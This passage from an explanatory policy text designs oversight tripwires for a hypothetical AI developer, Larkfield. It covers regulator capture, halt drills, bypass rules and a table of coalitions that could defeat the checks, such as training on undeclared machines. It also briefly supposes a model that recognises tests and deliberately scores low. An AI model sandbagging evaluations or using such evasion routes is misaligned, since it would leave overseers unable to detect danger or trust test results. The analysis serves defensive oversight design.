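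The registered trip level helps against both abuses, but Larkfield's clause still doesn't limit how often inspectors may test. If a test wrongly flags 2% of safe models and its errors are independent, 30 tests of a safe model will produce at least one false trip 45% of the time (1 − 0.98³⁰). A hostile regulator could therefore keep testing until it got the result it wanted. The law should allow inspectors one test after each alarm and a fixed number of unannounced tests a year, and each test should be logged before it starts.

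The clause also doesn't specify who appoints the inspector. Choosing the inspector by lottery from qualified teams would make it harder for officials to pick a lenient or harsh one. When the regulator refuses a reset, it should publish the measurement behind its decision and explain how it treated other developers with similar readings. A court could then spot a standard that the regulator applies only to Larkfield.

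Under the private agreement, any two of the five keyholders can call an immediate halt. Two of them, the monitor and the regulator, are in Larkfield's home country, so the government could force a halt by pressuring both. Requiring the two calls to come from different countries would prevent this but would reduce safety somewhat. If each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of failing to call when it should, the group would miss about one real danger in 790 instead of one in 2,200. The higher miss rate is probably acceptable because the automatic halt would still be in place.

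### Splitting the regulator's powers

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) makes an economic argument for having more than one regulator. In their model, even if each regulator may try to make a private deal with the company, splitting the tasks and the means of monitoring between them can make such deals less damaging.

For example (the figures are invented), suppose Larkfield has sent false compute counts and also has weak security. Hiding either problem would be worth $10 million to Larkfield if the other didn't exist, but hiding both is worth $30 million, because Larkfield would lose a major contract if both came out. A single regulator who discovers both can demand up to $30 million in favours, such as well-paid jobs for its officials.

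Now suppose one regulator checks compute and another checks security, and neither knows what the other has found. A regulator that wants to be sure Larkfield will pay can't ask more than $10 million for its silence, since its discovery may be the only one, so the two can safely demand $20 million between them. A government that rewards honest reports has to match what the regulators could get for staying silent, so splitting the work reduces the necessary rewards from $30 million to $20 million.

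The result depends on regulators making only safe offers, which the company will accept no matter what it has to hide. A regulator willing to risk a refusal could demand more. The two regulators must also keep their findings from each other, or they could bargain jointly. This is a theoretical result, and real officials may want promotion or a quiet life more than money.

Separation also has drawbacks. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that having two regulators reduces the extra profit a company makes from knowing more than they do, but also makes production less efficient. He argues that governments use several regulators because governments have limited ability to keep commitments. This matters for trip levels because an agency may promise to be strict and then relent when a valuable model gets close to one.

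For frontier AI, the biggest drawback of having two agencies may be that they would compete for the same few experts. They would also ask developers many of the same questions and each hold a copy of the developers' secrets. Giving both agencies the same job would lead to more missed trips if both had to agree, or more false trips if either could act alone.

It is therefore better to give the two agencies different jobs. One could cap the trip levels while the other runs the lottery for inspectors, and the test result would trigger any halt automatically. Neither agency could stop a particular trip by withholding its agreement. But if both answer to the same president, one instruction could influence both, so they could still fail together.

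### Outside checks on the regulator

| Remedy | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed funding | Budget cuts after an unpopular decision | Officials can still direct a well-funded agency |
| Published findings | Quiet favours and selective enforcement | Outsiders can't see a test that nobody ran |
| Citizen suits | A regulator that won't enforce the law | Courts may refuse to hear the case |
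| A second jurisdiction | Pressure from the home government | The other government may favour its own developers |
| An evaluator outside the executive | Evaluators who answer to the government's buyers | It may be unable to order anything |

Fixed funding would come from a levy set in law for several years at a time. The levy shouldn't depend on how many models the regulator approves, because the regulator would then earn more by being lenient.

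Publishing findings helps only if somebody uses them. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a regulator that may side with industry but must hold a hearing where advocacy groups can challenge its proposals. The hearing's value depends partly on how effective those groups are. Advocacy groups working on AI are badly outnumbered. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. Publishing the test version, the score and the regulator's reasons would at least spare smaller groups the work of uncovering them.

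A citizen suit lets a private person ask a court to enforce a law when the regulator won't. In American federal courts, that person normally needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury of their own. Dillingham and colleagues describe a case about White House pressure on social media companies under President Biden. An appeals court found the pressure unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling for lack of standing and never decided whether the pressure was lawful. Someone who fears what an unreleased model might do could easily face the same obstacle.

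A second jurisdiction is easier to arrange because one of Larkfield's keyholders is already a foreign AI institute. The institute can repeat tests and publish the results even if the home regulator doesn't want them published. The institute's own government may want to slow Larkfield down, which is another reason to require calls from two countries.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, either in an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment. The team would test the models that government offices use and report to Congress and, where possible, the public. Under *Bowsher v. Synar*, it couldn't decide that a model had triggered a legal halt. It could still publish a result that contradicted the regulator's, and the regulator would have to explain the difference. Dillingham and colleagues suggest that, until Congress acts,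 independent researchers test the commercial versions, since many officials use the same models as the public.

### Where to look and whether to act

All these precautions reduce the regulator's freedom, and there is good evidence that some of that freedom is valuable. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, and required it to assign the extra inspections at random. Compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly.

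One likely reason is that the random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose. To separate the effect of extra visits from that of random assignment, the economists built a model of how the regulator chose its targets and fitted it to the experiment. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

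The threefold difference comes from the model, so it depends on the model's assumptions. The finding is more striking because the regulator had poor information about pollution. Experienced inspectors evidently choose where to inspect better than a lottery would, and people inspecting AI systems may too. An odd gap in a log or a nervous engineer could guide them better than any formula.

However, the study is about how officials choose which plants to inspect. It doesn't show that they should be free to ignore a violation once they find it. The European Commission used that freedom when it cancelled the fines for Spain and Portugal. A tripwire can let inspectors choose which model, data center or set of logs to examine, and still make the consequence of a violation automatic.

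A captured inspector can also abuse the freedom to choose where to look, by avoiding a favoured company or visiting a disliked one every week. A few random inspections make it harder to shield a favoured company, with only a modest loss of benefit. Suppose a regulator makes 40 inspections a year across all developers, and each one it chooses does three times as much good as a random one. If it chose 30 and the other ten were drawn by lottery, it would keep 83% of the benefit of choosing all 40 (100 ÷ 120). Comparing the two groups would also show whether the regulator's choices were finding more problems than random inspections.

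To guard against the second abuse, Larkfield's law can require publication of the number of visits to each developer and cap the number of tests that could trigger a halt. Inspectors could still examine records as often as they liked. When they run a test, the testing computer should send the score straight to the log, before anyone at the regulator has seen it.

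## Putting the parts together and testing them

All the parts of Larkfield's tripwire are now in a contract, a log and a draft law. The specification below combines them and adds a few missing figures, such as how often outsiders repeat the hacking test.

### The full specification

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Signals | Larkfield logs a compute count every day and a hacking-test score every two weeks |
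| Trip levels | A count above the declared budget, a score of 50% or more, two missing counts in a row, or a gap of more than 5% between the count and the power readings. All stay fixed until the run ends |
| Calls | Any keyholder can call a trip. Two from different countries can call an immediate halt |
| Log | Larkfield runs it, and readers require signatures from four of the five witnesses |
| Attestation | The machines answer a fresh challenge from the monitor every day, and their reports also go to the log |
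| Outside test | Once a month, the foreign AI institute repeats the hacking test on a model it copies from the cloud provider's storage |
| Response | Report the same day, inspect after two days, halve the computing power after a week without a result |
| Halt | Follows if the inspector's test also trips, or after 14 days without a result. Larkfield and the provider each have six hours to stop the run |
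| Cutoff | The provider also cuts off access if two daily approvals in a row fail to arrive |
| Reset | Takes effect 48 hours after three of the five keyholders sign, unless the regulator publishes reasons for refusing. Larkfield then trains at half speed for a week and must pass another test |
| Bypass | Three keyholders sign, for one signal at a time and at most 24 hours |
| Audit | A lottery picks the auditor, a shared fund pays it, and another team repeats half the audits |

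The specification depends on these assumptions:

- The run lasts 90 days, and Larkfield trains only on machines it rents from one provider.
- The hacking test shows what the model can do, even if Larkfield or the model itself tries to score low.
- Nobody can forge a signature or extract an attestation key.
- The power readings are accurate enough to reveal a 5% gap.
- The witnesses, the inspectors and the three foreign keyholders are honest and independent of everyone else.
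- The home country has passed the law and enforces it, and nobody can leave the contract before the run ends.

The assumption about the hacking test is the weakest. If the model recognises tests and scores low no matter who runs them, honest overseers will see nothing wrong.

Even if every assumption holds, the tripwire is slow to catch a lying developer. Suppose the model passes 50% just after the institute's monthly test, and Larkfield reports 45%. The institute might not find out for a month, and the inspection could take another 14 days, so the halt would come about 45 days late, which is half the run. An outside test every two weeks would cut the delay to about 28 days and is probably worth the extra cost.

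### Who could defeat it

A coalition wins if it can finish a dangerous run before anyone outside it finds out and stops the run. Openly refusing to stop doesn't count as a win, because the courts can deal with that. In the table, "supplier" means the cloud provider and the chip maker acting as one, and everyone outside the coalition is honest.

| Coalition | What it can suppress | Who would notice | How soon | What would still happen |
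|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | A high test score | The foreign institute | Within a month | Inspection, then a halt |
| Monitor | Its own alarm | The other keyholders, from the log | A day | Another keyholder calls the trip |
| Auditor | A false figure it has found | The team repeating audits | Weeks, or never | The daily and monthly checks continue |
| Regulator | Penalties for ignoring a halt | The keyholders | Days | Larkfield and the supplier stop anyway |
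| Supplier | The cutoff | Larkfield and the monitor | Six hours | Larkfield stops the run itself |
| Larkfield and monitor | A high score, or a gap between count and power | The institute, or the university laboratory | A month for the score, a week for the gap | Inspection, then a halt |
| Larkfield and auditor | A high score and the audit that would expose it | The institute | Within a month | Inspection, then a halt |
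| Larkfield and regulator | The legal halt, by registering a loose trip level | Anyone who reads the published level | Before the run | Two keyholders can halt the run under the contract |
| Larkfield and supplier | The whole run, on undeclared machines | Perhaps only their own staff | Perhaps never | A halt stops only the declared run |
| Monitor and auditor | An alarm and the audit finding about it | The other keyholders | A day | Another keyholder calls the trip |
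| Monitor and regulator | Two keyholders' alarms | The three foreign keyholders | A day | Any one of them calls the trip |
| Monitor and supplier | An alarm and the cutoff | Larkfield | Six hours | Larkfield stops the run itself |
| Auditor and regulator | An audit finding and any penalty | The team repeating audits | Weeks, or never | The daily and monthly checks continue |
| Auditor and supplier | Errors in the job and power records | The monitor | A day | The gap counts as a trip |
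| Regulator and supplier | The cutoff and any penalty | Larkfield and the monitor | Six hours | Larkfield stops the run itself |
| Larkfield, monitor and auditor | Scores, gaps and audit findings | The institute, or the university laboratory | A month for a score, a week for a gap | Inspection, then a halt |
| Those three and the regulator | All of that, and the legal halt | The foreign keyholders | Within a month | Two of them can halt the run under the contract |

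The smallest winning coalition is Larkfield and its supplier. They could train a harmless model on the declared machines and a dangerous one on other machines, under another customer's name. The job numbers, the power readings and the model that the institute tests all come from the supplier, so every outside check would cover only the harmless run. Larkfield gains much less from recruiting the monitor, the auditor and the regulator, because the foreign keyholders' evidence doesn't pass through any of them. Coalitions without Larkfield achieve little, since an honest developer would stop its own run.

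The winning coalition would have to be larger if, every month, inspectors counted the advanced chips at all the provider's sites and asked each large customer directly how much computing it had used. Accountants similarly ask a company's bank, instead of the company, to confirm its balance. Any large amount of computing that no customer confirmed would count as a trip. Larkfield and the supplier would then also need a customer willing to lie. The inspectors would have to check that each large customer was a real business, because Larkfield could otherwise set up a shell company. A halt would cost Larkfield so much that it could probably afford to pay a third conspirator, but more people could then expose the scheme and claim the reward.

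A developer that owns its data centers is its own cloud provider. Google, for example, trains its models on its own chips in its own buildings. Under this specification, such a developer could defeat the tripwires alone, so its data centers would need outside inspectors and meters from the start.

The coalition of four could still win if the regulator's government ordered the provider to keep the machines on. The foreign keyholders could make that order public but could not prevent it.

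### Five tests, in order

The tests first check that an alarm gets through and that a halt works. They then interfere with the messages and signatures the tripwire relies on, and finish with a restart.

1. Seeded events. The auditor arranges for a false score of 56% to enter the log on a day the monitor doesn't expect. It has already logged a commitment stating that this score is a test. The monitor passes if it reports the trip the same day.
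2. A live halt drill. Two keyholders call a halt without warning. Larkfield and the provider pass if each can stop the run within six hours without the other's help.
3. A missing heartbeat. The auditor blocks one daily count, and nothing should happen. On a later date it blocks two in a row, which should cause a trip. It then does the same with the approvals that the monitor sends to the provider, and two missing approvals should cut off Larkfield's access.
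4. A witness disagreement. On a practice log with its own key, the operator shows the witnesses two conflicting histories. Each witness should refuse to sign the second history it sees. One refusal should leave the log running, and two should stall it.
5. A timed reset. The keyholders receive a reset request that contains the hash of the wrong model, which they should refuse. They then receive a correct request, and the auditor times each step until training restarts.

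The auditor logs a commitment before seeding an alarm, so nobody can later pass off a real alarm as a test. Everyone should treat the seeded alarm as real until the auditor opens the commitment. The witness test needs a practice log because two conflicting signed histories of the real log would be evidence of fraud.

One successful test is weak evidence that a monitor works. A monitor that catches 20 seeded events in a row could still be missing up to about 14% of such events, at 95% confidence (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 5%, it would have to catch 59 in a row.

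Larkfield should run all five tests with a small practice model before the real run starts. A live halt during the run takes at least two of the 90 days, or about 2%, because even a drill has to end with a proper reset. One such drill per run still seems worth the lost time, since people often fail to stop things even when the equipment works. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who was caught at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign worked, but they support practising. Trained professionals hesitate too. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about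 3% of the unstable landing approaches they are supposed to abandon.

Drills also have to be realistic. The *Deepwater Horizon*, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that the crew had held fire drills every Sunday at 10:30 and had excused the people who were busy drilling the well. They had never practised losing control of the well and abandoning the rig in one drill. The captain didn't know he had the authority to disconnect the rig from the well, and during the emergency he asked a colleague for permission. The investigators recommended rules on how often and how randomly drills are held. Larkfield's drills should therefore come at unpredictable times, include the night shift, and sometimes combine two problems, such as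 a halt while the monitor is offline.

AI companies have only begun to do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic a score of 50% for its incident procedures, partly because its policy at the time promised to develop procedures and "run exercises" without describing any existing ones. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for both discussion and practical exercises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes that AI companies, computing providers and government agencies rehearse together. It also recommends reviews that don't assign blame, so that the people closest to a failure will describe it honestly.

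A halt drill should check that everything has stopped. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an AI agent, from the model itself down to the power supply, and warns that a halt at one of them can leave the activity running elsewhere. At Larkfield, the drill should confirm that the power readings fall and that no other copy of the model is still running. Stopping a training run is fairly safe because engineers can save their work and shut down. Stopping a model that customers rely on may be more like shutting down a chemical plant, where workers have to follow a set order to avoid an accident.

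Resets need as much practice, and lawmakers have mostly neglected them. Perez examined 40 AI laws, policies and similar documents and found that only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specified when the system may start again. A staged restart took place in June 2026, after the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages over the next three weeks, after training a filter to block a known way around its safeguards. Larkfield's week at half speed follows the same idea of restarting in stages.

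### How often to test

A tripwire spends most of its life waiting, so it can break without anyone noticing. Chemical plants have the same problem with emergency valves. Their engineers use proof tests, which are regular checks meant to reveal hidden failures. For a device that rarely fails, the average share of time it is out of action is about

```
failure rate × test interval ÷ 2
```

*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of university lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, derives this formula. The chance of a failure between two tests is roughly the failure rate times the interval between them. A failure is equally likely at any moment in that interval, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

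Suppose Larkfield's tripwire has 0.1 hidden failures a year, or one every ten years. With yearly tests, it is not working 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 5% of the time. With monthly tests, the figure is 0.1 × (1/12) ÷ 2, or about 0.4%. The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant and that every test finds and fixes every failure.

Real tests miss some failures. A seeded score, for instance, shows that the monitor is awake but not that the provider can cut off the machines. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from a maker of industrial control systems, gives a version of the formula in which the failures that tests can't find stay hidden for the system's whole life. If Larkfield's monthly tests find 80% of failures and the system runs for five years, the two parts are

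```
found by tests:      0.8 × 0.1 × (1/12) ÷ 2  ≈  0.3%
missed by tests:     0.2 × 0.1 × 5 ÷ 2       =  5.0%
```

The total is 5.3%, slightly worse than the figure for one complete test a year. Frequent partial tests therefore can't replace an occasional live halt that exercises every part.

If training continues during a two-week repair, the repair adds another 0.4% (0.1 × 14 ÷ 365), about as much as hidden failures add under complete monthly tests. Pausing the run during repairs avoids this. Extra monitors would add little, because shared failures dominate here as they do in reactors. In a three-sensor example from Lundteigen and Rausand, shared failures account for about 87% of the remaining risk even though only 10% of failures affect all three sensors.

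Nobody knows the failure rate of an AI tripwire, and a single developer would take a long time to measure it. At 0.1 failures a year, a tripwire would on average pass nine or ten yearly tests before failing one. Developers should pool their test results to get an estimate sooner.

The formula also applies only to accidental failures. If Larkfield knew the test dates, it could disable the tripwire after each test and restore it just before the next one. The tripwire would then pass every test even though it was off almost all the time, so at least some tests need random dates.

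### Bypass rules and the *Deepwater Horizon*

According to the Coast Guard, the crew of the *Deepwater Horizon* routinely set certain gas detectors to "inhibited", so that gas would show up on a control panel but no alarm would sound. The rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that the general alarm was also inhibited and that managers "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning", as Claims Journal (2010) reported. He said this had gone on for a year, according to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010).

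The Coast Guard gives a somewhat different account of the general alarm. The officer on watch had to sound it by hand once two or more gas detectors had gone off. Several went off, but she sounded the alarm only when the explosions came. "It was a lot to take in," she told investigators. The detectors also weren't set to shut down the engines automatically, and nobody had trained the bridge crew on when to shut them down themselves. Doing so early might have prevented or delayed an explosion near the engines, but it could also have let the rig drift and damage its connection to the well.

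The crew had also bypassed a system that cut the power to a control panel when gas might get in. The chief electrician had heard that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the company's whole fleet did the same.

These bypasses didn't cause the blowout, and nobody can know how many lives a working alarm would have saved. The alarms were inhibited to let people sleep, which was understandable, since tired crews make mistakes. But the measure became permanent because nothing forced anyone to reconsider it. Four rules would make it much harder for a bypass to become permanent at Larkfield.

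- Time limit. A bypass lasts at most 24 hours, and extending it takes new signatures.
- Second approval. Three keyholders must sign, and Larkfield isn't one of them. Step Change in Safety's *Bypassing Safety Controls*, guidance for the offshore industry, tells workers to get authorisation before disabling a safety control. That is sensible, but it wouldn't have helped on the rig if, as Williams testified, the managers themselves wanted the alarms off. The approver should be someone who doesn't suffer from the false alarms.
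- Log entry. Larkfield logs the bypass in advance, as it does each test, and lists the signals affected.
- Automatic return. The signal switches back on when the bypass expires. If it doesn't, the missing readings count as a trip.

Larkfield should also fix whatever keeps causing bypasses. If it requests a bypass for the same reason three times in a run, the keyholders can refuse the next request until engineers have dealt with the false alarms. Total bypass time also matters, because four hours a month leaves a signal off for about 0.5% of the time, more than hidden failures do under complete monthly tests.

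### Judging someone else's design

These questions should expose most weak designs:

1. What exactly trips it, and can an outsider repeat the measurement?
2. Who can change the trip level after a run has started?
3. What happens if the readings stop?
4. Does the consequence follow if every official does nothing?
5. Could the developer show different people different versions of the log?
6. Who can end a halt, and what evidence do they see that the developer didn't supply?
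7. Who chooses and pays the monitor and the auditor?
8. What is the smallest group that could defeat it, and do any of its members share an owner or a government?
9. Would it detect training on machines that the developer hasn't declared?
10. When did it last stop a real training run, and how long did that take?
11. For how many hours was each signal bypassed last year, and why?

The last two questions are especially useful because they have to be answered with records instead of promises. A developer with a good design but no record of a drill doesn't yet know whether the tripwire works.

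### What could start now

| What it needs | Parts |
|---|---|
| The developer's own decision | Fixed trip levels, advance logging of tests, bypass rules, practice halts |
| Contracts with outsiders | Witnesses, heartbeats, seeded events, outside tests, shared keys, power meters, the provider's cutoff |
| New law | Halts that bind unwilling developers, protected inspectors, large penalties and rewards, confirmation by other customers |
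| New hardware | Chips that count their own operations or stop without a licence |

Most of the specification could therefore be put into practice without new technology. Developers can already stop training when they choose to. Perez notes that Anthropic rolled back a model's training in February 2026 and froze some of its training environments in April, but disclosed neither until August. With a shared log, outsiders would have known about both when they happened.

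Companies could use the White House accord to add some of these parts. As Perez points out, it contains nothing about halting an AI system, but the companies could write seeded events and a live halt drill into their contracts with the auditors they have promised to hire. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord suggests lawmakers may later turn its steps into law.

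Contracts won't bind a developer that refuses to sign one, and other customers have no reason to tell inspectors how much computing they use unless the law requires it. But law alone may not be enough for AI agents. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for economic and social harms, but mostly technical for agents and physical harms.

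The new chips are probably years away. Until they arrive, a developer that owns its data centers can hide a run more easily than Larkfield can, so such a developer needs resident inspectors with access to every building that contains enough chips for a frontier training run.
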